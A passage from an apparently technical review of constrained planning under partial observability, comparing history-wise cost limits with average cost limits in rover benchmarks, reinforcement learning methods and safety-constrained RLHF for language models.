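| LightDark | 100 | 0.1 | Per history | 28.00 | 0.017 | 2% |
| Spillpoint | 10 | 0 | One | 3.90 | 0.001 | 80% |
| Spillpoint | 10 | 0 | Per history | 3.93 | 0.001 | 90% |

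On the Tiger problem, local multipliers more than halved the share of runs that went over budget. With a single multiplier, $\lambda$ settled at a low value and the agent opened a door immediately, whereas the search with local multipliers spent more time on plans in which the agent listened first. But the formal problem limits only the mean cost. Both versions met that limit, and the original algorithm earned more reward, so it was the better solution to the formal problem.

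The LightDark results are more favorable. The difference in reward is small compared with the standard errors of about 7.5, and the new version used much less of its budget. It also searched more efficiently, with 63% of simulations going to the largest safe first step, up from 49%. The agent chose that step in 82% of runs instead of 65%. On Spillpoint, any leak exceeds the budget, so one high multiplier is enough, and the results differ by a single run out of ten.

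Recursive dual ascent still addresses the problem in which the budget is set at the start. Its local multipliers discourage exceeding the budget after later histories but don't forbid it, and setting more multipliers can take longer. Stocco and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no safety guarantee if the search stops early. They suggest using it to plan for RC-POMDPs, but their experiments don't test this.

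The local budgets can make the search miss the best plan under a starting budget. After "rocky", the rover's local multiplier would settle near 2, where the two caves score equally, and the search would choose cave A half the time. Approaching the caves would then appear to be worth 9, so the rover would take the bypass. The bypass avoids the loss from replanning but gives up the value of 12 that the starting budget allows.

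### Planners from 2026

Research on the starting-budget problem has continued since ARCS. The learning method in *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* treats only the most recent part of each history as the state. This limits the length of the histories, but under a history-wise budget, the state would not distinguish two agents with the same recent observations and very different remaining budgets. A designer would have to add the remaining budget to the state.

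*Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* (2026) changes the measure of cost instead. CVaR (conditional value at risk) is the average cost over the worst outcomes, which make up a chosen share of all outcomes. For the worst half of outcomes after "rocky", it is 10 in cave A and 4 in the other cave, compared with ordinary averages of 8 and 2. CVaR gives more weight to bad hidden states, but the planning model has no budget to carry forward between steps.

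### How hard the problem is in general

RC-POMDPs are at least as hard to solve as POMDPs, since any POMDP becomes an RC-POMDP if given a budget too large to matter. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (2025) summarizes the classic results. Solving a POMDP with a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, among the hardest problems solvable with polynomial memory. With no final step, finding an optimal policy is undecidable, so no algorithm can do it for every problem. *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) shows that even useful approximations can't be computed efficiently in general unless P = NP, in which case every NP-complete problem would have an efficient solution.

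These results concern long tasks. If the number of steps is small and fixed, a planner can find the best policy for an ordinary POMDP in polynomial time by checking the whole tree. *Approximability of Constant-horizon Constrained POMDP* (Khonji, Jasour and Williams, 2019) proves that with a constraint applied at the start, finding the best deterministic plan is NP-hard. This holds even when there are two steps, the state is fully visible, and the agent can only take the one available action or stop at each step.

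Their proof uses the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. In a simple version, the weights are scaled to add up to 1, and the first step leads to state $i$ with probability $w_i$, the weight of item $i$. Acting again there earns $v_i/w_i$, where $v_i$ is the item's value, and carries a 50% risk of failure. Choosing to act again in state $i$ therefore adds $v_i$ to the expected reward and $w_i/2$ to the total risk. If the risk limit is half the weight limit, finding the best plan solves the knapsack problem.

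For short tasks, the stricter constraint of an RC-POMDP is easier to plan for than a single expected-cost limit. When all histories share one limit, a decision after one history affects which actions the agent can take after the others. An RC-POMDP constrains each history separately, so once the planner knows the cost accumulated along a history, it can choose what to do there without considering other branches. Because an optimal admissible policy can be deterministic, the planner can solve an RC-POMDP with a short, fixed horizon by searching the tree of histories, as it would for an ordinary POMDP.

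Randomizing also removes the difficulty for short tasks with a starting budget, because a coin toss lets the agent pack a fraction of an item, and a linear program can solve that version efficiently. Khonji and colleagues prefer deterministic plans, arguing that people rarely trust random decisions in safety-critical systems.

They also give an approximation method that always meets the constraint and earns at least $1-\epsilon$ of the best deterministic reward. Its running time grows in proportion to

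$$\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,|A|^{3h}\,|O|^{3(h-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of steps and $|A|$ and $|O|$ are the numbers of actions and observations. For three actions, two observations and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this is about 13 million when $h = 3$ and about $3 \times 10^{23}$ when $h = 10$.

More general methods exist when the agent can see the state. McMahan's *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* gives a polynomial-time approximation for limits on expected cost, the chance of failure and the cost of every run, including versions that apply throughout a task. The resulting policy may slightly exceed its limit. Gan and Mandal's value-set iteration offers a similar guarantee for limits on future cost. In a POMDP, McMahan's method would face the same obstacle as value-set iteration, because the number of reachable beliefs can grow exponentially with the length of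 the task.

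## How much reward history-wise constraints give up

The reward lost to a history-wise constraint is the best reward under a starting budget minus the best reward in an RC-POMDP with the same budget. This loss can't be negative, because every admissible policy also meets the starting budget. For the rover, it can be worked out by hand. For larger problems, Ho and colleagues' experiments provide estimates, but these also reflect the solvers' shortcomings.

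### The price at each budget

Under a starting budget, the rover's best reward rises by 2 for each extra unit of budget between 2 and 5, then stays at 12. In an RC-POMDP, the best reward rises in jumps because each useful plan becomes admissible at a specific budget. Following the sensor requires a budget of 2, taking the bypass requires 5, and always entering cave A requires 8.

| Budget | Best reward, starting budget | Average cost | Best reward, RC-POMDP | Average cost | Price |
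|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 10 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| 4.99 | 11.98 | 4.99 | 6 | 2 | 5.98 |
| 5 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 12 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 8 | 12 | 5 | 12 | 5 | 0 |

Loosening the budget can increase the reward that history-wise constraints give up. As the budget rises from 2 to 5, the increase helps only a rover that may offset higher costs after one report with lower costs after another, so the reward given up grows to almost 6 before the bypass becomes admissible.

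At a budget of 8, the history-wise constraint gives up no reward, only because the rover drives into cave A after "rocky" under both rules. An engineer who raises the budget from 5 until the loss disappears therefore also removes the protection against that action.

With a budget of 4, the rover earns 4 fewer units of reward under the RC-POMDP than under the starting-budget rule, and its average damage falls from 4 to 2. An engineer could get the same policy by keeping the starting-budget rule and lowering the budget to 2. With a budget of 5, the rover gives up 2 units of reward under the RC-POMDP, and the danger only moves to different histories, with no reduction in average damage. Under the starting-budget rule with a budget of 4, it could earn the same reward of 10 with a fifth less average damage, although it would sometimes enter cave A after a "rocky" report.

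So at some budgets the RC-POMDP only makes the rover more cautious overall, while at others it makes the rover give up reward to spread risk evenly. Whether an even spread is worth the lost reward depends on who bears the damage, as the earlier comparison of worn wheels and injured people showed.

### Rare branches with and without a way out

The price can also be large when the forbidden history is extremely unlikely. Suppose a rover with a budget of 5 can take a new route that earns 100. On 0.1% of trips, it finds a rockfall that makes a cost of 6 unavoidable, and on all other trips the route costs nothing. The expected cost at the start is

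$$0.001 \times 6 = 0.006,$$

which is about a thousandth of the budget. But once the rover sees the rockfall, its conditional cost is 6. No policy that takes the route is admissible, so the rover takes the bypass and earns 10.

The RC-POMDP yields 90 fewer units of reward here, and its average cost is higher, at 5 instead of 0.006. Making the rockfall rarer doesn't reduce the loss unless its probability is exactly zero. At one trip in a million, the loss is still 90. If the cost after a rockfall were 5 instead of 6, the route would be admissible at any rockfall probability.

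The rover has no compliant action left once it has seen the rockfall, so this is not a case of stochastic self-destruction. The rule applies one step earlier and keeps the rover out of any situation where it might become unable to comply.

Now suppose that the rover can turn back at the rockfall, at a cost of 4 and with no reward. The route becomes admissible, provided the rover turns back whenever it sees the rockfall. It then earns

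$$0.999 \times 100 = 99.9,$$

and the price drops from 90 to 0.1.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Take a plan that is optimal under the starting budget, and let $H$ be the set of histories at which it first breaks the history-wise limit. Suppose the agent has an admissible continuation from each of them, and let $\Delta R(h)$ be the expected reward it loses by switching to that continuation. Then

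$$\text{price} \le \sum_{h \in H} P(h)\, \gamma^{t(h)}\, \Delta R(h),$$

where $P(h)$ is the probability of history $h$ under the plan and $t(h)$ is its length. To see why, change the plan only at the histories in $H$. Its charged cost now stays within the budget along every history, so the new plan is admissible, and its reward has fallen by exactly the sum on the right. The best admissible policy earns at least that much.

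For the rover with a budget of 4, the coin-tossing plan breaks the limit only after "rocky". Its expected reward there is 8, while the cave, which stays within the limit, gives no reward. The bound on the expected reward given up is $0.5 \times 8 = 4$, which equals the actual loss. With a budget of 5, the bound is $0.5 \times 12 = 6$, but the actual loss is only 2 because the rover can take the bypass instead.

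A history-wise limit therefore gives up little reward when dangerous histories are rare and the agent can still back out of them. If it can't back out, the loss can be large however rare those histories are. An engineer who finds such a branch in a model can try to add an exit. If nothing the rover does later can change the damage, the engineer can instead count the expected cost of 0.006 when the rover sets out.

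### What an extra observation can cost

In an RC-POMDP, the rover's best reward also depends on how much information its sensor provides, and more information can raise or lower that reward. The table compares three rovers that differ only in their sensors. The rover with no sensor learns nothing about the caves as it approaches them.

| Budget | No sensor | 80% accurate | Perfect sensor |
|---|---|---|---|
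| 1 | No admissible plan | No admissible plan | 6 |
| 4 | No admissible plan | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 12 | 12 | 10 |
| 10 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

With a small budget, the rover needs the sensor. Both caves have an expected cost of 5 before any report, so a rover with a budget of 4 and no sensor can't enter either one. A sensor lets it find the cave that is probably clear.

With a budget of 5, even a nearly uninformative sensor lowers the rover's best reward from 12 to 10. If the sensor is right 51% of the time, a "rocky" reading raises the expected cost of cave A to 5.1, which is over budget and rules the cave out.

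The lost reward can also depend on details that a modeller might consider minor, such as the sensor's exact accuracy. With a budget of 8, the rover can enter cave A after either report if its sensor is 80% accurate. At 85%, the accuracy in Ho and colleagues' experiments, the conditional cost after "rocky" is 8.5, so the rover has to take the bypass.

None of this can happen under a starting budget, because the rover can ignore any report it has no use for. It can happen in an RC-POMDP, so a planner that compares sensors by their value there could recommend the worse one. An engineer who wants the rover to know about the rocks has to choose the sensor on other grounds.

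### The benchmark problems and solvers

Ho and colleagues compared ARCS, their search algorithm for RC-POMDPs, with five other solvers on four kinds of problem:

- the two-cave counterexample, with a budget of 5;
- Tiger, in which listening costs 1 and the budget is 1.5 or 3;
- constrained RockSample, in which a rover on a square grid decides which rocks to inspect and sample before it leaves. RockSample(5,7) has a grid five cells wide and seven rocks, and the budget is always 1;
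- Tunnels, in which a rover chooses among three tunnels with rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Their chances of containing rocks are 80%, 40% and zero, and the budget is 1.

The problems range from 2 states, in Tiger, to 247,809 in RockSample(11,11).

The main baseline is CGCP, a column-generation algorithm by Erwin Walraven and Matthijs Spaan. It solves a series of ordinary POMDPs with different penalties on cost, then mixes the resulting policies so that their average cost meets the starting budget. This is the near-optimal solver whose rover drove into observed rocks about half the time. CGCP-CL is the same algorithm but replans at every step from the current belief and remaining budget. The other baselines are CPBVI; CPBVI-D, a version of CPBVI that Ho and colleagues restricted to deterministic policies; and Exp-Gradient, another solver for ordinary constrained POMDPs.

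Ho and colleagues gave each solver except CGCP-CL 300 seconds to plan, then simulated its policy 1,000 times, for at most 20 steps per run. CGCP-CL had 300 seconds to plan each action, so a 20-step run could take 100 minutes, and they simulated it only 100 times.

### ARCS against CGCP

ARCS found an admissible policy for every problem, and its remaining budget did not go below zero in any run. The last column below gives the share of CGCP's runs in which the remaining budget went below zero.

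| Problem | Budget | ARCS reward | ARCS cost | CGCP reward | CGCP cost | CGCP violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two caves | 5 | 10.00 | 5.00 | 12.00 | 5.19 | 51% |
| Tiger | 1.5 | −75.08 | 1.42 | −62.10 | 1.54 | 67% |
| Tiger | 3 | −5.75 | 2.98 | −1.69 | 3.00 | 75% |
| RockSample(4,4) | 1 | 6.52 | 0.52 | 10.43 | 0.51 | 51% |
| RockSample(5,7) | 1 | 11.77 | 0.95 | 11.98 | 1.00 | 41% |
| RockSample(7,8) | 1 | 6.61 | 0.96 | 10.78 | 0.95 | 36% |
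| RockSample(11,11) | 1 | 5.99 | 0 | 5.99 | 0 | 0% |
| Tunnels, 80% accurate sensor | 1 | 1.03 | 0.44 | 1.61 | 1.01 | 50% |
| Tunnels, 95% accurate sensor | 1 | 1.01 | 0.27 | 1.68 | 1.06 | 49% |

The two-cave results match the hand calculation. ARCS takes the bypass every time, and CGCP always enters cave A, which violates the limit whenever the report is "rocky".

Ho and colleagues describe ARCS's rewards as generally competitive, which is fair for RockSample(5,7), where the difference of about 0.2 is smaller than its standard error, but generous for most of the other problems. ARCS earned 17% less than CGCP in the caves and 36% to 40% less on RockSample(4,4), RockSample(7,8) and both versions of Tunnels. Percentages mean little for Tiger, where the rewards are negative, but the differences there are also several times their standard errors. The tie on RockSample(11,11) doesn't show how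 much reward history-wise constraints give up, because within 300 seconds both algorithms found only the plan of driving straight to the exit without touching a rock.

CGCP kept its expected cost within the starting budget. Its mean cost is above the budget in four rows, but never by more than two standard errors.

On Tunnels, ARCS earned less reward than CGCP but also had a much lower average cost. With the 80% accurate sensor, its reward was 0.58 lower and its average cost was 0.57 lower. On the two RockSample problems with large reward gaps, the average cost hardly changed, as with the rover at a budget of 5. Running CGCP again with a starting budget of 0.44, ARCS's average cost, would show how much of the lost reward on Tunnels comes from general caution, but Ho and colleagues don't report such a run.

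In Tunnels, a better sensor also had different effects under the two rules. When its accuracy rose from 80% to 95%, CGCP earned slightly more reward at about the same cost, while ARCS earned about the same reward and cut its average cost by more than a third.

An RC-POMDP rover could probably earn more without a sensor. Driving over a tunnel's rocks takes two steps at a cost of 1 each, so entering the middle tunnel without readings has an expected cost of about $0.4 \times 2 = 0.8$, which is within the budget. If that tunnel is as long as the most rewarding one, its discounted reward is about 1.44, compared with the 1.03 that ARCS earned with its sensor on. Extra observations can therefore lower reward outside the two-caves example too, though the size of the loss here assumes that ARCS's policy is close to the best admissible policy.

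### What replanning costs

An agent that plans under a starting budget and replans as it goes might avoid this loss of reward. Ho and colleagues tested this by comparing CGCP with CGCP-CL, which updates the remaining budget as an RC-POMDP does.

| Problem | Reward, planned once | Reward, replanned | Violations, planned once | Violations, replanned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two caves | 12.00 | 6.12 | 51% | 0% |
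| Tiger, budget 1.5 | −62.10 | −72.42 | 67% | 76% |
| Tiger, budget 3 | −1.69 | −2.98 | 75% | 14% |
| RockSample(4,4) | 10.43 | 1.66 | 51% | 78% |
| RockSample(5,7) | 11.98 | 9.64 | 41% | 18% |
| RockSample(7,8) | 10.78 | 11.17 | 36% | 20% |
| RockSample(11,11) | 5.99 | 0.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Tunnels, 80% accurate | 1.61 | 1.22 | 50% | 31% |
| Tunnels, 95% accurate | 1.68 | 1.17 | 49% | 27% |

Replanning lowered the average reward on eight of the nine problems. The exception was RockSample(7,8), where the replanned reward has a standard error of 1.53, so the small gain could easily be chance. The standard error on its violation rate is 0.13, which is more consistent with about ten runs than with a hundred. On both Tiger problems, the fall in reward is within two standard errors.

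The drop on RockSample(4,4), from 10.43 to 1.66, is much too large to be chance. Lack of computing time probably doesn't explain it, since the replanning agent had 300 seconds for each action on a problem with only 201 states. Lack of time is a more plausible cause on RockSample(11,11), where no solver found a good plan.

Replanning also left many violations. Ho and colleagues write that it reduces the violation rate. It did in most cases, but the rate rose on RockSample(4,4) and on Tiger with the smaller budget. CGCP-CL tracks its remaining budget, but each new plan only has to meet that budget on average. If the plan randomizes between a low-cost action and a high-cost one, and the high-cost one is selected, the remaining budget can fall below zero at the next step.

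ARCS earned more than the replanning agent in the caves and on RockSample(4,4), RockSample(5,7) and RockSample(11,11), where the replanning agent earned nothing. The replanning agent earned more on Tunnels and RockSample(7,8), but with violations in 20% to 31% of runs. The case for ARCS over replanning is therefore strong where replanning loses a good early option, such as the bypass, and weaker elsewhere.

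The two-cave result contains a small puzzle. A replanning rover that enters the other cave after "rocky" should have an average cost of 1.5 with an 85% accurate sensor, but the reported average is 3.25, with a standard error of 0.31. The reported figure is exactly what the rover would average if its alternative to cave A at that point cost a flat 5:

$$0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 1.5 = 3.25.$$

This would also explain why the rover never violated the limit. If it has 5 left and the alternative costs 5, any chance of entering cave A would put its expected cost over the limit, so it can't randomize. In the version where the alternative costs 1.5, a replanning rover could enter cave A half the time after "rocky" and earn 9 on average. The experiment probably used different costs from those in the appendix, and its loss from replanning is larger than the appendix's version implies for a rover that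 can randomize.

### What the violation rate measures

The violation rate is measured against the RC-POMDP's limit. ARCS enforces that limit, so its rate is zero on any problem where it works as designed, while CGCP's objective permits runs over the limit. CGCP's rates of 36% to 75% show that policies under a starting budget often break the stricter limit, and not just in a contrived example, but they do not show that CGCP fails at the task it was designed for.

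The rate also ignores how far a run goes over budget. The reported averages put a limit on this. A run counts as a violation only if its charged cost exceeds the budget, and over many runs the average charged cost equals the average actual cost. It follows that

$$\text{average cost} \ge \text{violation rate} \times \text{budget}.$$

For CGCP on RockSample(4,4), both sides are 0.51. The runs that violated the limit therefore cost about 1.0 each, the full budget, and the other runs cost almost nothing. Allowing for sampling error, the typical violation exceeded the budget by less than about a tenth. Some of these runs may have used exactly the budget, which the RC-POMDP allows, and a rounding error would be enough to count them as violations. In the caves, by contrast, each violation is a choice with an expected cost of 8.5 against a budget of 5. A table that also gave the average overrun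 would distinguish these two cases.

### How much of the gap comes from the solver

The reward given up is the difference in reward between the best policy under the starting budget and the best admissible policy. The experiments instead compare the policies that CGCP and ARCS found in five minutes, which may not be the best ones. The measured gap overstates the reward given up if ARCS misses the best admissible policy, and understates it if CGCP misses the best policy under the starting budget.

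ARCS is likely to fall short on larger problems because it can't reuse plans across beliefs as freely as SARSOP, the standard POMDP solver that CGCP uses.

The RockSample(11,11) result offers a way to check this. Driving straight to the exit earned 5.987 at no cost, which is what an exit reward of 10 is worth after a discount of 0.95 for each of ten steps:

$$10 \times 0.95^{10} \approx 5.987.$$

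If the smaller grids follow the same rules, driving straight to the exit earns at least $10 \times 0.95^3 \approx 8.57$ on RockSample(4,4), which is four cells wide, and $10 \times 0.95^6 \approx 7.35$ on RockSample(7,8), which is seven cells wide. Both plans incur no constraint cost, so they are admissible. ARCS earned only 6.52 and 6.61 on these grids, well below those figures even after allowing for sampling error. Driving straight to the exit would cut the gap to CGCP from 3.9 to 1.9 on RockSample(4,4) and from 4.2 to 3.4 on RockSample(7,8). The two largest RockSample gaps would then be poor estimates of the reward lost to history-wise constraints.

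The comparison with CPBVI is weaker evidence for ARCS than it looks. Ho and colleagues say ARCS beats both versions of CPBVI on every measure. ARCS wins easily on RockSample(5,7) and RockSample(7,8), where both versions earned no reward and incurred no cost. On Tunnels, both versions had a mean cost of about 1.6, which exceeds even the starting budget, so they are not valid solutions there. But by taking the most rewarding tunnel, they earned 1.92, nearly twice as much as ARCS. Ho and colleagues also had to fill in details missing from the original description of CPBVI, and they used only 30 sampled beliefs because larger samples took too long.

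Exp-Gradient's rewards are also hard to compare with the other solvers' because it sometimes exceeded the budget. On Tiger with a budget of 1.5, it earned −3.71, far more than any other solver, but its mean cost was 2.29. It also exceeded the starting budget on Tiger with a budget of 3 and on the middle two RockSample problems.

Some figures for CPBVI-D differ between the main results and the appendix:

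| Problem | Violations, main results | Reward | Cost | Violations, appendix | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two caves | 0% | 6.10 | 3.54 | 0% | 6.19 | 3.61 |
| Tiger, budget 3 | 9% | −9.49 | 2.76 | 0% | −178 | 0 |
| RockSample(4,4) | 0% | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0% | −0.32 | 3.08 |

The difference for the caves could come from two sets of random runs. The Tiger entries describe two different policies, since a cost of zero means that the agent never listened. The appendix entry for RockSample(4,4) can't be right, because the average cost can't be 3.08 if no run has a cost above the budget of 1. These errors concern a secondary solver and don't affect the comparison of ARCS with CGCP, whose figures agree in both places.

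## Average cost limits in trained agents and language models

The dangerous policies so far came from planners given a correct model of the world, but an agent can also learn a policy by trial and error, which is called reinforcement learning. Constrained reinforcement learning usually limits the same quantity, the expected total cost from the start. *CAPSULE* (2026) notes that the earlier methods CPO, PCPO and FOCOPS define safety in expectation and may therefore still produce violations. An agent that learned the rover's task perfectly under an expected-cost limit of 5 would enter cave A after "rocky", because no policy within that limit has a higher expected reward.

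### A guarantee averaged over training

*Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* studies agents that learn under a limit on expected cost without seeing the state. Its method uses only the last $l$ actions and $l+1$ observations as the state.

This works if old observations gradually stop mattering. The paper assumes that whenever two agents with different beliefs take the same action and see the same thing, the distance between their beliefs shrinks by at least a factor of $1-\kappa$. The error in any policy's expected reward or cost is then at most

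$$\delta(l) = \frac{2(1-\kappa)^l}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the designer lowers the cost limit by $\delta(l)$, every policy that meets it in the simplified model also meets the original limit.

The bound can be too loose to be useful unless the window is long. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the bound is 12.5 at $l = 4$, which is more than the largest possible total cost of 10. At $l = 10$ it falls to about 0.2, but the paper's test problem, with five observations and four actions, then has about 50 trillion possible windows. In the experiments, longer windows brought the results closer to the optimum.

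The rover problem violates the assumption because the rocks never move. After one "not rocky" report, the rover's belief that cave A is rocky is 0.2, and after two it is about 0.06. A "rocky" report then raises these beliefs to 0.5 and 0.2, so they end up further apart.

The guarantee also averages over the policies that the algorithm produces during training. The theorem bounds how far their average cost can exceed the limit, so a policy under the limit can offset one over it. Suppose the rover's limit is 4 and two-thirds of the training policies always enter cave A, at a cost of 5, while the rest follow the sensor, at a cost of 2. The average is exactly 4, so the measured violation is zero even though most of the policies exceed the limit. The paper acknowledges that the theorem guarantees nothing about any one policy, including the last.

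The average cost limit guarantees even less about a single history. In the test problem, an agent crosses a seven-by-seven grid to reach a goal and incurs a cost of 1 for each step in an unsafe cell. One of the agent's five possible observations is "near-hazard". The limit would allow a policy under which the agent often enters unsafe cells after this observation, provided it rarely enters them otherwise.

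### Why a policy needs to know what it has spent

Enforcing a budget on total cost after every history requires information about past costs that a short window can lose. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) give a two-step example. The agent first takes either a free action or one that costs 1. Both lead to the same state, where it can take a risky action that costs another 1. If the total may not exceed 1, the risky action is allowed after the free start and forbidden after the costly one. A rule based only on the current state and action gives the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Milosevic and colleagues call this *history aliasing*.

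Their theorem is about rules for judging actions, and it doesn't imply that every memoryless policy will exceed the cost limit. Here the agent chooses its first action, so a deterministic policy reaches the second state in only one way and can account for the cost already incurred. The policy needs memory when chance determines the first cost, as in McMahan and Zhu's example of an anytime constraint.

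The theorem assumes the agent sees the state, but the same thing happens when it has only a belief, because two rovers can hold the same belief with different budgets left. An agent that knows the model and its whole history can calculate the expected cost it has been charged, but one that keeps only a recent window of history needs the spent or remaining budget as an extra input.

Milosevic and colleagues' own method doesn't use budgets. At each step, it multiplies the current and all later rewards by a factor that shrinks as the size of any violation grows, as if the agent might not survive the violation. This suits limits such as the torque on a walking robot's knee, where staying within the limit at one step doesn't make up for exceeding it at another.

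Their formal constraint is still an average. It requires a minimum probability of surviving to a random time, and early times are more likely than late ones. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a policy that always survives until step 300 and then always fails has a survival probability of $1 - 0.99^{300} \approx 0.95$, so it would satisfy a 90% minimum.

The survival probability is also a poor measure of how bad a violation is. Suppose a violation of size $c$ multiplies the chance of survival by $e^{-c}$. A 10% chance of a violation of size 10 and a 10% chance of one of size 1,000 both give a survival probability of almost exactly 0.9, but the expected costs are 1 and 100.

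Milosevic and colleagues' experiments also show that costs can be very uneven across episodes. On three of eight tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard benchmark, a policy trained without a constraint had violations in 18%, 13% and 11% of episodes. In the last case its mean discounted cost was 4.8, so the episodes with violations averaged about 44. These agents had no cost limit, so they weren't offsetting high costs in some episodes with low costs in others to meet one. But under the benchmark's criterion, a policy is safe if its mean cost per episode is at most 25, whether it incurs 25 in every episode or 250 in one episode out of ten and zero in the rest.

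### The same limit at every state, without memory

Applying a limit at every state can make learning unstable if the agent has no memory. In *Recursive Constraints to Prevent Instability in Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki, 2021), an agent that sees its position stands between a failure state on its left and a second state on its right. From the second state, it reaches the goal 30% of the time and otherwise returns to where it was. Each step reduces its reward by 1, so it gets more reward by finishing quickly, even if it fails. The agent moves in its chosen direction 70% of the time, and its probability of failure must be at most 0.85.

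Always going right has a risk of 0.59. Going left once and then right has a risk of 0.82, which is within the limit, and ends the task sooner, so the learner switches to going left. But a policy without memory then goes left every time, which has a risk of 0.89, over the limit. The learner switches back to going right, where going left once is again within the limit, so it keeps alternating between the two.

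Lee, Sedwards and Czarnecki solve this by keeping earlier constraints in force, so an action that has exceeded the limit once stays forbidden. The learner then settles on going right. Because early estimates of risk are unreliable, their algorithm starts with the chance of failing at the next step, which doesn't depend on later choices, and then extends the horizon.

An agent with memory could do better by going left on its first visit and right on every later one. Its risk would be 0.82 at first and at most 0.59 afterwards, so it would meet the limit after every history. By their formulas, with a discount factor of 0.95, it would lose 1.85 units of reward on average instead of 2.99.

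### Harm averaged over prompts

Developers of language models face a similar choice between an average limit and a stricter one. They often train a model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the model learns to write responses that score well on a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which responses people prefer. *Safe RLHF*, a method that Dai and co-authors introduced in 2023, adds a *cost model* that scores harmfulness. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both write out its constraint, which with a limit of zero is

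$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[C(x,y)\big] \le 0.$$

Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is the model's response, and a score above zero means the response is unsafe. Training adjusts a single Lagrange multiplier, which applies the same penalty weight to harm for every prompt.

The prompt corresponds to the rover's sensor report, since the model receives it before acting and can respond differently to each prompt. But prompts are only analogous to belief histories, because the formal problem has no hidden state. A real user's intentions are hidden, but the cost model scores only the text of the prompt and the response.

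The costs also differ from the rover's in that they can be negative. If costs can't be negative, a limit of zero on the average forces every cost to be zero. In Safe RLHF, however, a very safe response has a cost well below zero, which can offset the cost of an unsafe one.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, use the term "safety compensation" for safe responses offsetting unsafe ones in the average cost. In their example, a model gives one response with a cost of −10 and another with a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero even though half of its responses are unsafe. With the same two costs, up to two-thirds of the responses could be unsafe and the model would still meet the limit.

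Whether a model meets the limit therefore depends on the mix of prompts. If a developer adds harmless questions to the training set, the model can do more harm on the other prompts and still pass. The rover's operator could get much the same effect by counting cancelled trips. Rarity is also less reassuring here than it was for the rover, because a malicious user can send the same rare prompt as often as they like, while nobody can send the rover a "rocky" report on purpose.

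### Removing the credit for safe responses

Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, replaces each cost with $\max(C(x,y), 0)$, so safe responses count as zero and cannot offset unsafe ones. It requires the average of these new costs to be zero, which happens only if every response is safe. In the two-response example, the new average is 2.5, so the model violates the constraint.

During training, RePO improves only helpfulness for the safe responses in each batch and weighs helpfulness against harm for the unsafe ones. The weight on harm rises as long as any unsafe responses remain and never falls, but Peng and colleagues cap it to keep training under control. The capped weight penalizes harm but doesn't guarantee safety, because the model can still gain by giving an unsafe response if it is helpful enough.

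Their abstract describes a constraint on every prompt, but the formal limit is stricter because it applies to every response. A limit on the average cost for each prompt would let a model answer a dangerous question unsafely half the time, if its safe responses scored low enough. This is like the rover's coin toss after "rocky", which the RC-POMDP allows when $k = 2$ but not when $k = 3$.

A language model normally gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, so a limit that every possible response must satisfy is almost impossible to meet. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) describes this version as hard to solve with neural networks and reports that many earlier methods therefore relax it to a limit on the average.

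### What the tests found

Peng and colleagues tested RePO on two small models, Alpaca-7B and Llama3.2-3B, using prompts from the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset. They compared it with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the method of *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024), which trains for helpfulness and safety in separate stages. The reward and cost models that guided RePO's training also scored responses to held-out prompts. GPT-4o separately rated responses to 418 prompts from other datasets and 100 from PKU-SafeRLHF.

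| Model | Method | Change in helpfulness | Average cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | Before training | – | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | Before training | – | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
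| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

Safe RLHF brought Llama3.2-3B's average cost far below the limit of zero, yet 23% of the model's responses were still unsafe according to the cost model. RePO reduced this to 8.5% with no loss of helpfulness as measured by the reward model. SACPO increased helpfulness the most, but its average cost exceeded the limit.

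The table doesn't measure how much a stricter limit reduces helpfulness. Any model that meets the limit on every response also meets it on average, so the best model under the average limit must score at least as well on the training objective. If RePO nevertheless produces a more helpful model than Safe RLHF, part of the difference must come from how well the two methods train. Safe RLHF's models also stayed well below the average cost limit while becoming less helpful, which suggests they were far from optimal. For Alpaca-7B, Peng and colleagues compared RePO with a Safe RLHF model that Dai and co-authors had already released. For Llama3.2-3B, Peng and colleagues trained the models themselves but used a higher learning rate for RePO.

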